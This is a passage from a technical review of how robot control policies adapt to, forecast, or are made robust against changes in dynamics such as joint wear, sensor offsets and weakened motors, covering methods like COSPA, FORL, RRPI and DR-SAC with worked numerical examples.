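The method also worked on a real four-legged robot with weights attached to two of its legs. After four minutes of adaptation, or about 94 updates, its average score for following velocity commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. The test covered five commands, with five three-second trials of each. In simulation, TEMPO helped with slippery floors, rough ground and added loads, and the adapted policies did as well as the original when the robot returned to normal conditions.

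A possible explanation is that these changes push the robot into unfamiliar postures without greatly changing which actions are best there. The original policies had also trained only on flat ground with no variation, which left much room for improvement. A blocked joint would be a harder test, because the old Q network might still assign a high value to a 60-degree command and nothing in the loss would correct that estimate.

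### Acting before there is enough evidence

A policy always takes some uncorrected actions before it can correct itself. RoboAda sends its first block of 16 commands as planned and needs four to six blocks to estimate how much weaker the robot has become. At fifty commands a second, that would take between 1.3 and 1.9 seconds. A robot arm that falls short can reach again, but a walking robot may have fallen by then. Run and Ding point out that signs of a hidden change may appear only after consequential actions. For example, an arm can't detect that an object is heavy until it lifts it.

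Ordinary work may also never reveal the change, as with the dormant faults in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*. Often it reveals some errors much better than others. *Force/Torque-Based Kinematic Adaptation for Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2026) studies a robot pushing a peg into a hole. The push involves no commanded rotation, so it quickly reveals sideways errors in the robot's model of its own geometry but provides little information about the tool's length. Even when contact rocked the peg slightly, the information about length was about 50 times weaker.

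Such gaps can be harmless. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves that, for its controller, errors in parameters that the motion doesn't exercise remain uncorrected but affect neither stability nor performance. Those errors could start to matter if the robot's movements change.

### Mistaking a sensor fault for a change in dynamics

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats changes in observations and changes in dynamics as separate kinds of shift, but both can cause the same prediction error. Suppose a joint turns 10 degrees as commanded but its sensor registers only 5. RoboAda would get the same ν as it would for a motor at half strength and would eventually double the command, so the healthy joint would turn 20 degrees.

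A faulty sensor can hurt performance even without a mistaken correction. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), shifting or removing a single sensor reading reduced a simulated robot's reward, although the robot's dynamics had not changed.

A second, independent measurement can help tell the two apart. Cosmos Policy predicts future camera images as well as actions, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared those predictions with what the camera recorded. For most of the changes they examined, an episode with the change had a larger mismatch than a normal episode at least 97 per cent of the time. For hidden loads, the figure was 78 to 83 per cent. If the joint sensors register half the planned movement while the camera shows all of it, the fault is more likely to be in the sensors. RoboAda doesn't make this check, because it relies on the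 robot's own motion sensors.

### When better predictions do not improve actions

*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) examines the type of world model that JEPA-TTT adapts, but without changing the dynamics. On a block-pushing task, one extra round of training reduced prediction error by 32 per cent and raised planning success from 90.0 to 94.4 per cent. Further training kept reducing the error, but across the next fifteen saved models the correlation between error and success was −0.010. On a task with two rooms, error fell by 93 per cent, but success also fell, by 0.7 percentage points. The tests could not detect differences smaller than about four to seven points, so a small benefit remains possible.

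A planner needs to rank actions correctly, and a model with lower average error can still rank them worse. Suppose two actions would earn 10 and 12. A model that predicts 5 and 7 has a squared error of 25 on each but leads the planner to the better action, while a model that predicts 11.2 and 10.8 has a squared error of only 1.44 on each but leads it to the worse one.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) found this kind of trade-off in a block-pushing experiment, where an intervention lowered total error over long horizons but made the predicted differences between actions less accurate. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), a simulated agent entered a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes because of errors about one quantity that determined the correct goal, and the problem was not visible in the total error.

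Planners also consider actions that lead far from the training data. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. The average prediction error over recorded steps can be small even when that gap is large.

JEPA-TTT's improvements are compatible with these findings, because its model was badly wrong at first and even a rough correction could restore the right ranking. Its smallest reduction in error, 45 per cent, came with its second-largest gain in score, from 0.127 to 0.619. On one of the changes to the two-jointed arm, error fell by 82 per cent but the score reached only 0.688, compared with 0.999 for a model trained from scratch on 3,000 episodes of the changed dynamics. A large prediction error is therefore a good reason to start adapting, but a drop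 in that error doesn't show when the agent is ready or when to stop.

*Juno* (2026) updates its world model on every trajectory, since a failed action still shows how the environment responds, but it updates its policy only on executions that pass a success check. This prevents the policy from imitating its failures, but it requires a success signal that many deployed robots don't have.

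## Can future changes be predicted from time-ordered logs?

Engineers can predict some future changes from time-ordered logs, but only those that continue a pattern already in the logs. If a robot's ankle has lost about a degree of its range every month for two years, they can estimate next month's range and prepare a suitable policy before the robot takes a step. A context encoder can recognise the ankle's condition only after the robot has moved. In simulation, methods that predict changes have improved performance when conditions change in a regular way or recur.

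### The pattern of change has to stay the same

In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) call the basic assumption higher-order stationarity, meaning that the environment may change but the way it changes stays fixed. An ankle that loses one degree of range each month satisfies this assumption, even though its range is different every month. They warn that useful predictions may be impossible if changes can be arbitrary.

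Even a regular pattern can be misleading if the agent's own actions cause it. In an example from the same paper, a robot completes a daily task either by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers later rewards for both gaits. Suppose each day of running lowers them by 1 per cent. Running still earns a quarter more than walking on any given day, so a method that treats the wear as externally caused will choose running every day. Over 100 days, the running robot earns a total of 634, while a robot that always walks earns 800. A forecaster trained on the running robot's logs would also wrongly predict that the decline will continue after a switch to walking.

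The methods below all assume that the agent's actions don't affect how conditions change. This assumption is reasonable for the weather but doubtful for joint wear, because a harder gait can wear a joint faster.

### Predicting the condition of the next episode

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Datasets with Structured Non-Stationarity* (Ackermann, Osa and Sugiyama, 2024) uses logs from several deployments during which conditions gradually changed, for instance through wear. Each deployment is an ordered series of episodes. A hidden variable z describes the current condition, which stays constant within an episode and changes between episodes according to a rule that all deployments share. The controller used to collect the logs had no access to z, so it behaved in a way that worked fairly well in every condition.

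Their method, COSPA, first estimates z for every logged episode. An encoder turns each transition (s, a, r, s′) into a vector of two, four or eight numbers, and the estimate is the average of these vectors over the episode. Since the logs don't contain the correct values, the encoder learns from a matching task. A second network summarises a deployment's episodes so far, and a classifier uses the summary to pick out a later episode of that deployment from among episodes of other deployments. The loss has the same form as DORA's contrastive loss, but the logs only need to show which deployment each episode came from, not which dynamics it had. The classifier can only do this reliably if the encoder captures something that links earlier and later episodes in a deployment, such as how far a joint has worn. A slightly bent leg would also link them, so on real robots the encoder might learn to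 identify the individual machine instead of its wear.

COSPA then adds the estimated z to every logged state and trains a policy with TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that favours high Q-values but penalises the squared distance from the logged action. Ackermann and colleagues weakened this penalty because the best action for a particular condition may be far from the old controller's compromise. A recurrent network learns to predict each episode's z from the z values of preceding episodes. During deployment, the policy has this prediction from the first step of each episode.

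The experiments tested COSPA on six simulated tasks. Two change the position of a goal, which alters the rewards. The other four alter the dynamics by changing the wind, an ant's weight or leg length, or the load on Barkour, a simulated version of a real four-legged robot. The table gives average returns over 20 runs.

| Task | Policy without z | Policy with the true z | COSPA |
|---|---|---|---|
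| Goal on a line | −51.0 | −20.8 | −18.6 |
| Goal on a circle | −52.3 | −31.5 | −36.4 |
| Wind | 18.9 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| Ant, body weight | 2,797 | 2,750 | 3,104 |
| Ant, leg length | 1,273 | 1,407 | 1,493 |
| Barkour, load | 17.2 | 18.7 | 18.1 |

COSPA had a higher average than the policy without z on every task, although the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap for the ant's leg length. The result for body weight is hard to interpret, because giving the policy the true weight didn't help at all. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the learned vector may express the similarity between weights better than the weight itself does. On Barkour, the predicted z raised the return by about 5 per cent, even though every policy also received the last three observations and actions, from which it could in principle have inferred the load.

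Prediction accuracy strongly affects performance. On the task with a goal on a circle, a policy performed significantly worse when it received the correct z only 84 per cent of the time. In another experiment, z jumped to a random value with increasing probability. BOReL, which infers z during the episode, did worse than COSPA when jumps were rare but better when they were frequent.

In the tests, the predictor received recent episodes recorded under the old controller. Once the new policy takes over, the recent episodes will come from it, and the encoder may wrongly represent the change of controller as a change in the machine's condition. DORA's debiasing loss addresses the same problem. The hidden variable took values from a fixed set, so the tests apparently included no machine more worn than those in the logs. If an ankle's limit is the first in the fleet to reach 45 degrees, engineers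 may predict that limit correctly and still have no data on how the robot should walk with it.

### Switching between conditions that return

If the same few conditions keep returning, engineers can prepare a policy for each. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) does this for bandit problems, in which actions earn rewards but don't affect later situations. The environment stays in one hidden state for a while, then jumps to another. In a search engine, the hidden state might be whether a user wants news or wants to shop.

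The method first divides the logs by hidden state. One version compares the average reward in the w rounds before each point with the average in the w rounds after it. It marks a change at the largest difference above a threshold, excludes nearby points, and repeats the search. Another version fits a hidden Markov model, in which each state has its own relation between actions and rewards, and the probabilities of moving between states are fixed. Both versions then train a separate policy on each state's share of the logs.

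During deployment, the version with the hidden Markov model keeps a probability Q(z) for each state and updates it after every reward:

new Q(z) ∝ Σ Q(z′) P(reward | action, z′) P(z | z′)

where the sum runs over the possible previous states z′. Suppose the delivery robot's route A succeeds 90 per cent of the time when a bridge is open and 30 per cent when it is closed, while route B always succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The bridge has a 1 per cent chance of opening or closing between trips, and the robot starts with a 99 per cent probability that it is open. After one, two and three failures in a row on A, the probability that it is closed rises to 7, 36 and 79 per cent. The robot then takes B with that same probability. In the earlier example, a robot that averaged over its whole history needed 501 trips to switch.

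The robot learns nothing about the bridge from trips on B, so the probability drifts back towards 50 per cent and the robot tries A more often. This makes the robot less likely to stay on B forever after a false alarm.

In a simulation with five actions and five hidden states, the best single policy earned an average reward of 0.550. Switching between policies earned 0.601 with the change detector and 0.621 with the hidden Markov model. Hong and colleagues also used six days of logs from Yahoo, where the task was to choose which of ten documents to show a user. On the following four days, the hidden Markov version had a relative click rate of 1.24, compared with 1.17 for the best single policy. The researchers simulated the clicks using rates estimated from the real data around each moment.

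The theory behind the change detector assumes that every change noticeably alters the old policy's average reward, so it doesn't cover dormant changes. Smaller changes take more data to detect. For a log of 100,000 rounds and a change of 0.3 in average reward, the guarantee at 95 per cent confidence requires a window of about 1,500 rounds and more than 6,000 rounds between changes. Both versions need rewards during deployment, which many robots don't have.

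Sometimes the dates of old records indicate which ones are relevant. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, 2025) train a policy for a future date by giving extra weight to past dates that share a feature with it. For a coming Saturday, records from past Saturdays get a weight of about 7 if the logs cover all days equally, and other days contribute only through a model of the rewards. A narrower feature, such as Saturdays in December, makes the selected records more similar to the target date but leaves fewer of them.

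Trained on a month of logs from a video app, this method made recommendations for the following month that scored 1.67 on average, compared with 1.48 for the best alternative. The score estimates how long users would watch each recommended video, divided by the video's length. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were 0.63 and 0.31 respectively, so the difference is smaller than its standard error. In simulations where the calendar explained little of the change, the method predicted future rewards about as accurately as older methods. Like Hong and colleagues, Shimizu and colleagues study changing rewards in settings without dynamics.

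### How FORL combines a forecast with recent movements

FORL, which *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* introduced in December 2025, corrects errors in what an agent observes. Its policy comes from ordinary offline RL on accurate logs. After deployment, the agent receives the observation

o = s + b

where s is the true state and b is an unknown offset. The offset stays constant during an episode but changes between episodes, as the calibration error of a robot's sensors might change from day to day. A single observation can't reveal b, because a reading of 12 could mean a position of 8 with an offset of 4, or a position of 3 with an offset of 9.

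One of FORL's two sources of information about the offset is Lag-Llama, a general-purpose time-series forecaster that needs no training on the offsets in question. It takes a series of past offsets and generates many possible values for each coming episode. The main version of FORL assumes that someone measures the true offsets later, for example when a technician recalibrates the sensors. The agent uses forecasts for the batch of episodes between one measurement and the next.

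The second source is the agent's own movement. A constant offset cancels out when we subtract one observation from the next:

(sₜ + b) − (sₜ₋₁ + b) = sₜ − sₜ₋₁

The agent can therefore calculate how far it has moved, even if it can't determine where it is. FORL uses a diffusion model to turn a series of movements and actions into possible positions. To train the model, FORL adds random noise to true states from the logs, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy state and the preceding movements and actions. During deployment, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 10 or 20 steps to produce a plausible state. Repeating this 50 times gives 50 candidates, which can lie in several separate areas.

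Suppose an agent in a maze moves north three times, and its north–south reading rises from 9 to 12. When it tries to move north again, the reading stays at 12. The agent must be just south of a wall, with at least three free squares behind it. If the maze has only three such places, at true positions 3, 8 and 15, the diffusion model should generate candidates near each of them, but which one is correct can't be determined from the movements alone.

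Now suppose the forecaster generates offsets of 1.5, 2.4 and 3.8. Subtracting these from the reading of 12 gives possible positions of 10.5, 9.6 and 8.2, with an average of 9.4. FORL selects the forecast position closest to any of the diffusion model's candidates. Here that is 8.2, which is 0.2 from the candidate at 8. If the true position is 8, this estimate is off by 0.2, while the average forecast is off by 1.4.

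FORL applies this rule separately to each coordinate d of the state:

estimate_d = the y_d that minimises | x_d − y_d | over all pairs (x, y)

where x is a candidate from the diffusion model and y a position from the forecaster. This is quick to calculate, but it ignores the connection between coordinates. If the diffusion model proposes positions (2, 8) and (9, 3), the rule could combine them into (2, 3), which might be inside a wall. The researchers also tried an alternative that weights each forecast by the density of nearby candidates. It did better than FORL's rule on a medium-sized maze for a simulated ant (57.1 against 48.7) but much worse on a large maze for a simple ball (16.2 against 38.8).

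### What FORL achieves

The researchers built a benchmark by adding offsets taken from real time series to standard simulated tasks. Four of the series record electricity use or demand, and one records exchange rates. The researchers scaled the offsets to the range of positions in each maze, so an uncorrected agent's estimate of its position could be far off.

The table shows average normalised scores over the five series, with five training runs for each. All four versions use the same underlying policies. The diffusion model alone doesn't need past offsets.

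| Task | No correction | Diffusion model alone | Forecasts alone | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, medium maze (maze2d-medium) | 10.0 | 57.1 | 37.2 | 74.1 |
| Ball, large maze (maze2d-large) | 3.5 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
| Ant, small maze | 16.1 | 53.6 | 44.9 | 75.1 |
| Ant, medium maze | 18.9 | 5.0 | 42.1 | 48.7 |
| Ant, large maze | 6.0 | 11.7 | 12.0 | 34.6 |

FORL averages 54.3 across the five tasks, compared with 28.7 for forecasts alone and 27.4 for the diffusion model alone. The two complement each other because movements narrow the position to a few places and the forecast helps choose among them. FORL also raised the score on a task with a robot arm and a cube from 5.2 with forecasts alone to 45.7, but in a simulated kitchen the score rose only from 18.1 to 21.3.

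FORL's performance depends considerably on the underlying policy. Its score in the ball's large maze rose from 38.8 to 71.9 when it used a policy trained to tolerate disturbed observations. That policy scored only 2.8 without any correction, so tolerance of small disturbances was not enough by itself.

FORL takes some time to benefit from movement. In the ball mazes, the diffusion model needs 128 steps of history, and until then the agent relies on the average forecast. A legged robot making fifty decisions a second would rely on that forecast for about two and a half seconds.

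### When nobody measures the past offsets

The diffusion model alone is useful if past offsets are never revealed. In the ball's medium maze, it scored 57.1, compared with 37.2 for forecasts made with an accurate history. But in the ant's medium maze it scored 5.0, worse than the 18.9 without any correction. It may have too often chosen the wrong place from several possible ones.

Another variant uses the diffusion model to estimate past offsets and passes them to the forecaster. It then combines the forecasts with new candidates, as FORL does. This raised the score in the ant's medium maze to 33.7 but lowered it in the ball's medium maze to 35.4. An engineer without past measurements would have to choose between the two variants without knowing which suits the task.

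### Why FORL would not recognise a jammed ankle

FORL's tests keep the dynamics fixed and change only the observations. The diffusion model can therefore learn from old logs, because an action still moves the agent as it did before. If a motor fails and the agent stops moving, the model may estimate that the agent is at a wall. FORL would then adjust the observed position without addressing the motor fault.

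FORL also assumes that the error is added to the true state. A preliminary test stretched or compressed the observations as well as shifting them. FORL scored 34.0 in the ball's large maze, compared with 7.7 for forecasts alone, so it can tolerate some departure from this assumption. The paper leaves more general distortions for future work.

A similar system for the jammed ankle would have to forecast how far the joint can turn and use a policy trained on a range of those limits. COSPA is closer to this than FORL because its hidden variable can describe the dynamics. Neither method has been shown to predict wear on a real robot.

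### A break without precedent

Suppose two robots have identical logs, in which an ankle's upper limit falls by a degree a month from 70 to 46 degrees. The following month, the first robot's limit falls to 45, but a gear breaks in the second robot and its ankle jams at 35. Any forecaster that uses only the logs must make the same prediction for both robots.

Records of earlier breaks could help engineers estimate how often breaks occur, but probably not when the next one will come. A record with no breaks is weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem. If forty robots have run for two years without a break, a monthly risk of 0.3 per cent per robot is still compatible with the data at the 95 per cent level. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the forty breaks next month is about 12 per cent.

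A wrong forecast can be worse than none. With offsets from exchange rates, the uncorrected kitchen policy scored 18.5, but subtracting the forecasts reduced its score to 2.8. FORL recovered only part of the loss, scoring 10.3. Across the maze tasks, exchange rates produced the largest forecasting errors of the five series, and FORL reduced their average by only 4 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for one of the electricity series.

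FORL has trouble recovering from a bad forecast because its estimate always comes from one of the forecaster's samples. In the maze example, if the agent is at position 3, the diffusion model may correctly propose that position. But the only forecasts are 10.5, 9.6 and 8.2, so FORL still chooses 8.2 and is wrong by more than five squares.

A safer design would treat the forecast as a first guess and drop it when the robot's movements consistently differ from what it predicts. The policy could then rely on a context encoder, which handles sudden changes better. But if no robot has ever walked with an ankle jammed at 35 degrees, the encoder won't identify that fault either, and engineers have to anticipate it and add it to training some other way.

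## Can a policy be prepared for a change on which there are no data?

Engineers can prepare a policy for a change that no log contains, but they have to specify in advance which changes are possible. If they expect the ankle to jam between 35 and 70 degrees, they can look for a gait that works acceptably throughout that range. Such a gait will usually be slower than the best one for a healthy ankle, and it may still fail if the ankle jams at 30.

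### Planning against the worst dynamics

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single dynamics P with an uncertainty set. The best robust policy is the one with the highest return under the worst dynamics in that set:

max over π of [ min over P in the set of J(π, P) ]

It may help to imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the dynamics under which it performs worst. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces this framework to two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

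Searching through complete sets of dynamics is rarely practical. Researchers therefore usually assume that the adversary can perturb each state–action pair separately, a property called (s,a)-rectangularity. The problem then splits into small local ones, and the Bellman equation needs only one change:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × min over p of E[ V(s′) ], with s′ drawn from p

Here p ranges over the next-state distributions that the set allows for that state and action. Replacing Q with the right-hand side is called a robust Bellman backup.

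Suppose action 1 leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state worth 0. Action 2 leads to states worth 8 or 7.5 with equal probability. Leaving out the immediate reward and discounting, the actions are worth 9 and 7.75, so an ordinary backup favours action 1. Now let the adversary move a probability of up to ρ from each action's better outcome to its worse one. The values become

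action 1: 10 × (0.9 − ρ) = 9 − 10ρ

action 2: 8 × (0.5 − ρ) + 7.5 × (0.5 + ρ) = 7.75 − 0.5ρ

They are equal when 9.5ρ = 1.25, or ρ ≈ 0.13. With a larger ρ, the robust backup favours action 2.

The price of this caution depends on what actually happens:

| Actual shift in probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of action 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Value of action 2 | 7.75 | 7.70 | 7.65 | 7.60 |

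Setting ρ to 0.2 selects action 2, which gives up 1.25, or 14 per cent of the achievable value, if nothing changes. Setting ρ to 0.1 selects action 1, which loses 1.6 if the shift is 0.3. The old logs establish only the first column of the table and, as in the two-route example, more of them would not show which column will apply next.

The robust backup also does not account for how likely a change is. If the shift will be either 0 or 0.3, action 2 is better on average only when the chance of the larger shift exceeds 1.25/(1.25 + 1.6), or 44 per cent. With ρ at 0.3, the backup chooses action 2 even if that chance is 1 per cent. This may be right for a robot that a single fall would destroy, but for one that can get up again, it gives up a lot of average performance to guard against an unlikely shift.

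A rectangular uncertainty set, which perturbs every state and action separately, adds further pessimism. Suppose a delivery robot spends 10 units of energy on each leg of a round trip, and wind can add 3 units in one direction while saving 3 in the other. The total is 20 in any steady wind. A rectangular set also allows a headwind both ways, which raises the total to 26, so the robot might refuse a trip that it could have completed in any steady wind. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, acknowledge that such sets can be too conservative for this reason. Similarly, a jammed ankle stops at the same angle in every posture, but a rectangular set allows it to stop at whichever angle is worst each time.

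### Too few data or a later change?

In papers on robustness, "uncertainty" often refers to two different things. The logs may contain too few examples to show how the old environment behaved, or the environment may change after the logs end. More data from the old environment reduces only the first kind.

In the example above, suppose an engineer estimates the probabilities from ten trials of each action and allows a margin of two standard errors. The margins are about 0.19 for action 1 and 0.32 for action 2, which give worst-case values of 7.1 and 7.6, so action 2 is better. After 10,000 trials of each, the margins shrink to 0.006 and 0.01, and action 1 is clearly better. Smaller margins are right for better estimates, but they leave almost no protection against a later fault.

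RRPI, a method by Lin and colleagues, trains several models of the dynamics on the same logs and treats this ensemble as the uncertainty set. In each backup, it uses the model that gives the lowest target value. Each new policy also stays close to the previous one, which keeps training stable. The models' predictions differ for actions that the logs cover poorly, so using the worst prediction lowers the value of those actions. When the logs cover an action well, the predictions are similar and, as Lin and colleagues note, the backup is almost an ordinary one.

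The old logs thoroughly cover the 60-degree ankle command, so every model in the ensemble will predict that the ankle reaches 60 degrees. RRPI therefore does not protect against a jam.

The experiments match this reading. On 18 standard datasets, RRPI had an average normalised score of 89.1, compared with 88.2 for the next-best method and 73.7 for CQL. When the researchers replaced the worst model with a randomly chosen one, scores fell on every dataset, mostly by 4 to 17 per cent. Planning for the worst model therefore helps when data are limited. But every test used the environment that produced the logs, so the results are no evidence for the paper's suggestion that the method copes better with extreme changes in the dynamics.

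### Widening the set around the logged dynamics

Distributionally robust offline RL adds a margin that doesn't shrink as the logs grow. Cui and colleagues allow any next-state distribution p whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old one, p₀, is at most δ. The adversary then has infinitely many distributions to choose from, but the worst-case average has an equivalent form with a single unknown number β:

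max over β ≥ 0 of { −β log E[ exp(−V(s′)/β) ] − βδ }, with s′ drawn from p₀

The exponential gives low-valued outcomes extra weight, and more so when β is small. Only the old dynamics appear in the formula, so old logs are enough to estimate it. For the two actions above, δ = 0.1 lets the adversary shift about 0.16 of the probability for action 1 and 0.22 for action 2. The values become 7.4 and 7.6, so action 2 is now the better choice. An engineer would find it hard to judge whether 0.1 is a sensible δ for a worn joint.

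Logs from a continuous environment almost never contain the same state and action twice, so they can't supply the average directly. Cui and colleagues' method, DR-SAC, trains a generative network on the logs and draws several possible next states from it. A second network estimates the best β for every state and action at once, which takes less than 2 per cent of the training time needed to solve for each β separately. The rest of the method follows SAC, which also rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions.

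The researchers trained agents on logs from unchanged environments and tested them in altered ones. When the length of a simulated pendulum changed by 20 per cent, DR-SAC outperformed SAC by 35 per cent. On a moon-landing task with a 20 per cent change in engine power, DR-SAC averaged 240 points, while every alternative scored below 180. With 30 per cent less power, it scored 9.8 times as much as SAC, but this ratio means little because a crash can bring the score to zero or below. On HalfCheetah, its advantage was about 6 per cent when the damping of the back joints varied by up to 50 per cent.

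These changes make familiar movements somewhat weaker or slower. But a jam can produce outcomes that were impossible under the old dynamics, and a Kullback–Leibler set of any size excludes those. If a healthy ankle commanded to 60 degrees never stopped at 50, no value of δ will add that outcome to the set, unless the generative network produces it by mistake.

Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, apply the same worst-case idea to imitation. They start with an agent that has learned many behaviours from logs without rewards. Belief-FB, described earlier, prepares such agents for changed dynamics with logs from several environments, but this method uses logs from only one. Four demonstrations then define the task, and the agent looks for a task vector z that minimises

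max over P of E[ ‖ π(s,z) − π_expert(s) ‖² ], with s drawn from the states the expert would visit under P

The adversary shifts weight towards states where the agent imitates badly, so the agent has to imitate well even in states that were rare in the demonstrations. This helps if the changed dynamics push the robot into unusual postures where the expert's actions are still right. The method can't produce a new gait for a jammed ankle, because in every state the agent still learns to copy what the expert did with a healthy ankle.

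The paper proposes two versions. The simpler one limits how far the distribution of visited states can move, using a bound of γε/(1−γ) for dynamics that differ by at most ε in total variation. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 out of a possible 1, which allows almost any distribution. The second version also requires that the expert could produce the distribution under some dynamics. It did best in most tests, which covered 60 combinations of task, physical change and training data. It took about ten minutes per task, while earlier robust imitation methods took more than five hours.

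The researchers also varied the size of the set for the heavier version, from 0.2 to 1.0, on a jumping task with altered ground stiffness. Larger sets gave slightly lower returns on the original ground, but returns fell more gradually on altered ground, where small sets led to a sharp drop. Agrawal and colleagues judged 0.8 the best compromise and used it in all their experiments. An engineer without data from the changed environment could at best measure how much a larger set lowers returns in the original environment, because its benefit appears only after a change.

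### Weakened motors and offline policies

Policies trained offline may need this protection more than others, since they have never had to recover from their own mistakes. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues tested this in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) by multiplying each motor command by a factor that stayed fixed throughout an episode. The factors differed from 1 by up to 30 per cent for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and by up to 50 per cent for Ant. The researchers either drew the factors at random or searched for the combination that lowered a given policy's return most.

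They compared three offline algorithms, trained on expert logs, with three online ones. The table shows average returns for each group.

| Robot | Training | Normal motors | Random factors | Worst factors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
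| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

The worst factors hurt the offline policies far more than the online ones on HalfCheetah and the ant. On Hopper, both lost about 85 per cent of their return. The table only weakly supports Ayabe and colleagues' conclusion that offline policies are also significantly more vulnerable to random factors. On the ant, for example, offline policies kept 69 per cent of their normal return and online ones 74 per cent. On HalfCheetah, the offline policies still had the higher return under random factors.

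Logs of mediocre walking produced more robust policies than expert logs. On HalfCheetah, switching from expert to mediocre logs raised the average return under the worst factors from 595 to 3,281, but lowered the return with normal motors from 10,814 to 5,536. The researchers attribute the gain to the wider range of situations in the mediocre logs. A slower gait may also be easier to maintain with faulty motors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

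They then tried adding the faults to the training data. Training on randomly altered expert logs made little difference to robustness. Training on logs altered by the worst factors didn't improve robustness, and average returns with normal motors collapsed to 454 on Hopper and 857 on HalfCheetah.

The way the logs were altered may explain this failure. The paper describes changing the recorded actions but not simulating their effects, so each altered command stayed paired with the original next state. Suppose a command of 10 turned a healthy joint by 5 degrees. If the motor loses 30 per cent of its strength, it needs a command of about 14.3 to make the same turn. The altered log would instead pair the turn with a command of 7. A policy that copied this would send 7 to the weak motor, and the joint would turn only about 2.5 degrees. STC, the method that rewrites old actions, corrects them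 in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore shows that changing the commands alone doesn't help, but it gives little evidence about logs from a robot whose motors were really weak.

### Practising with simulated faults

A year later, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, argued that the conservatism of offline RL is part of the problem. A weakened motor may need stronger commands that are rare or absent in the logs, and conservative methods discourage those commands no matter how long they train. They note that offline training can still work if the logs contain them.

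The proposed method first trains a policy on ordinary logs, then attacks it to find harmful factors to apply to the motors. Next, it trains the policy for a million steps in a simulator that sometimes applies these factors. This stage drops the penalty that kept the policy close to the logged actions. The table gives normalised scores, including those of a policy trained in the simulator for just as long without faults.

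| Robot | Test | Offline only | Practice without faults | Practice with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Normal motors | 111.1 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper | Worst factors | 13.7 | 16.7 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Normal motors | 96.6 | 92.7 | 89.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst factors | 12.1 | 41.0 | 55.3 |
| Ant | Normal motors | 119.9 | 127.7 | 130.0 |
| Ant | Worst factors | −21.0 | 32.9 | 91.6 |

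Practice with faults helped considerably on all three robots, although ordinary practice accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement on HalfCheetah. With normal motors, Hopper lost 27 points, the same kind of loss as in the worked backup, and Ant gained 10.

Another version makes faults more frequent when the policy is improving and less frequent when it is performing poorly. After three million steps, the policy scored 97.5 on Hopper with normal motors and 81.5 with the worst factors, so it recovered about half of the loss. On the ant, the corresponding scores were 130.8 and 118.5.

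At fifty decisions a second, three million steps amount to nearly 17 hours of practice. None of it has to happen on the damaged robot, or even after the damage. But it requires a simulator in which the policy can act and fall, and someone has to choose which faults to simulate. The final tests used new factors, but of the same kind and strength as those in training. The researchers point out that delayed commands and motors that reach their limit would need a different formulation. The jammed ankle would too, because scaling the command cannot move it past the stop.

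### Varying a model learned from the logs

Engineers without a simulator can learn a model of the dynamics from the old logs, alter it, and train the policy in the altered model. Ball, Lu and colleagues introduced this idea in *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment* (2021). They report in the abstract that changed dynamics could reduce the performance of existing offline methods by up to 90 per cent.

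They first train a model of the dynamics on logs from one environment. During policy training, they multiply each predicted change in the state by a random factor:

s′ = s + z × (predicted change)

where z has one number for each part of the state. If the model predicts that a joint will turn 5 degrees and its factor is 0.5, the policy experiences a turn of 2.5 degrees, much as it would with a weak motor. The policy also receives z as an input, so it can learn a different response to each value. After deployment, the agent estimates z by comparing the movements it observes with those the model predicts, which requires no rewards.

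This avoids some of the loss from using a single robust policy. In the worked backup, an agent that could tell how far the probabilities had moved would take action 1 after a small shift and action 2 after a large one, so it wouldn't lose 1.25 when nothing changed. But like an agent with a context encoder, it has to act before it can recognise the change. In tests on more than 100 changed settings of simulated robots, the method often produced successful policies where a leading offline method of the time failed.

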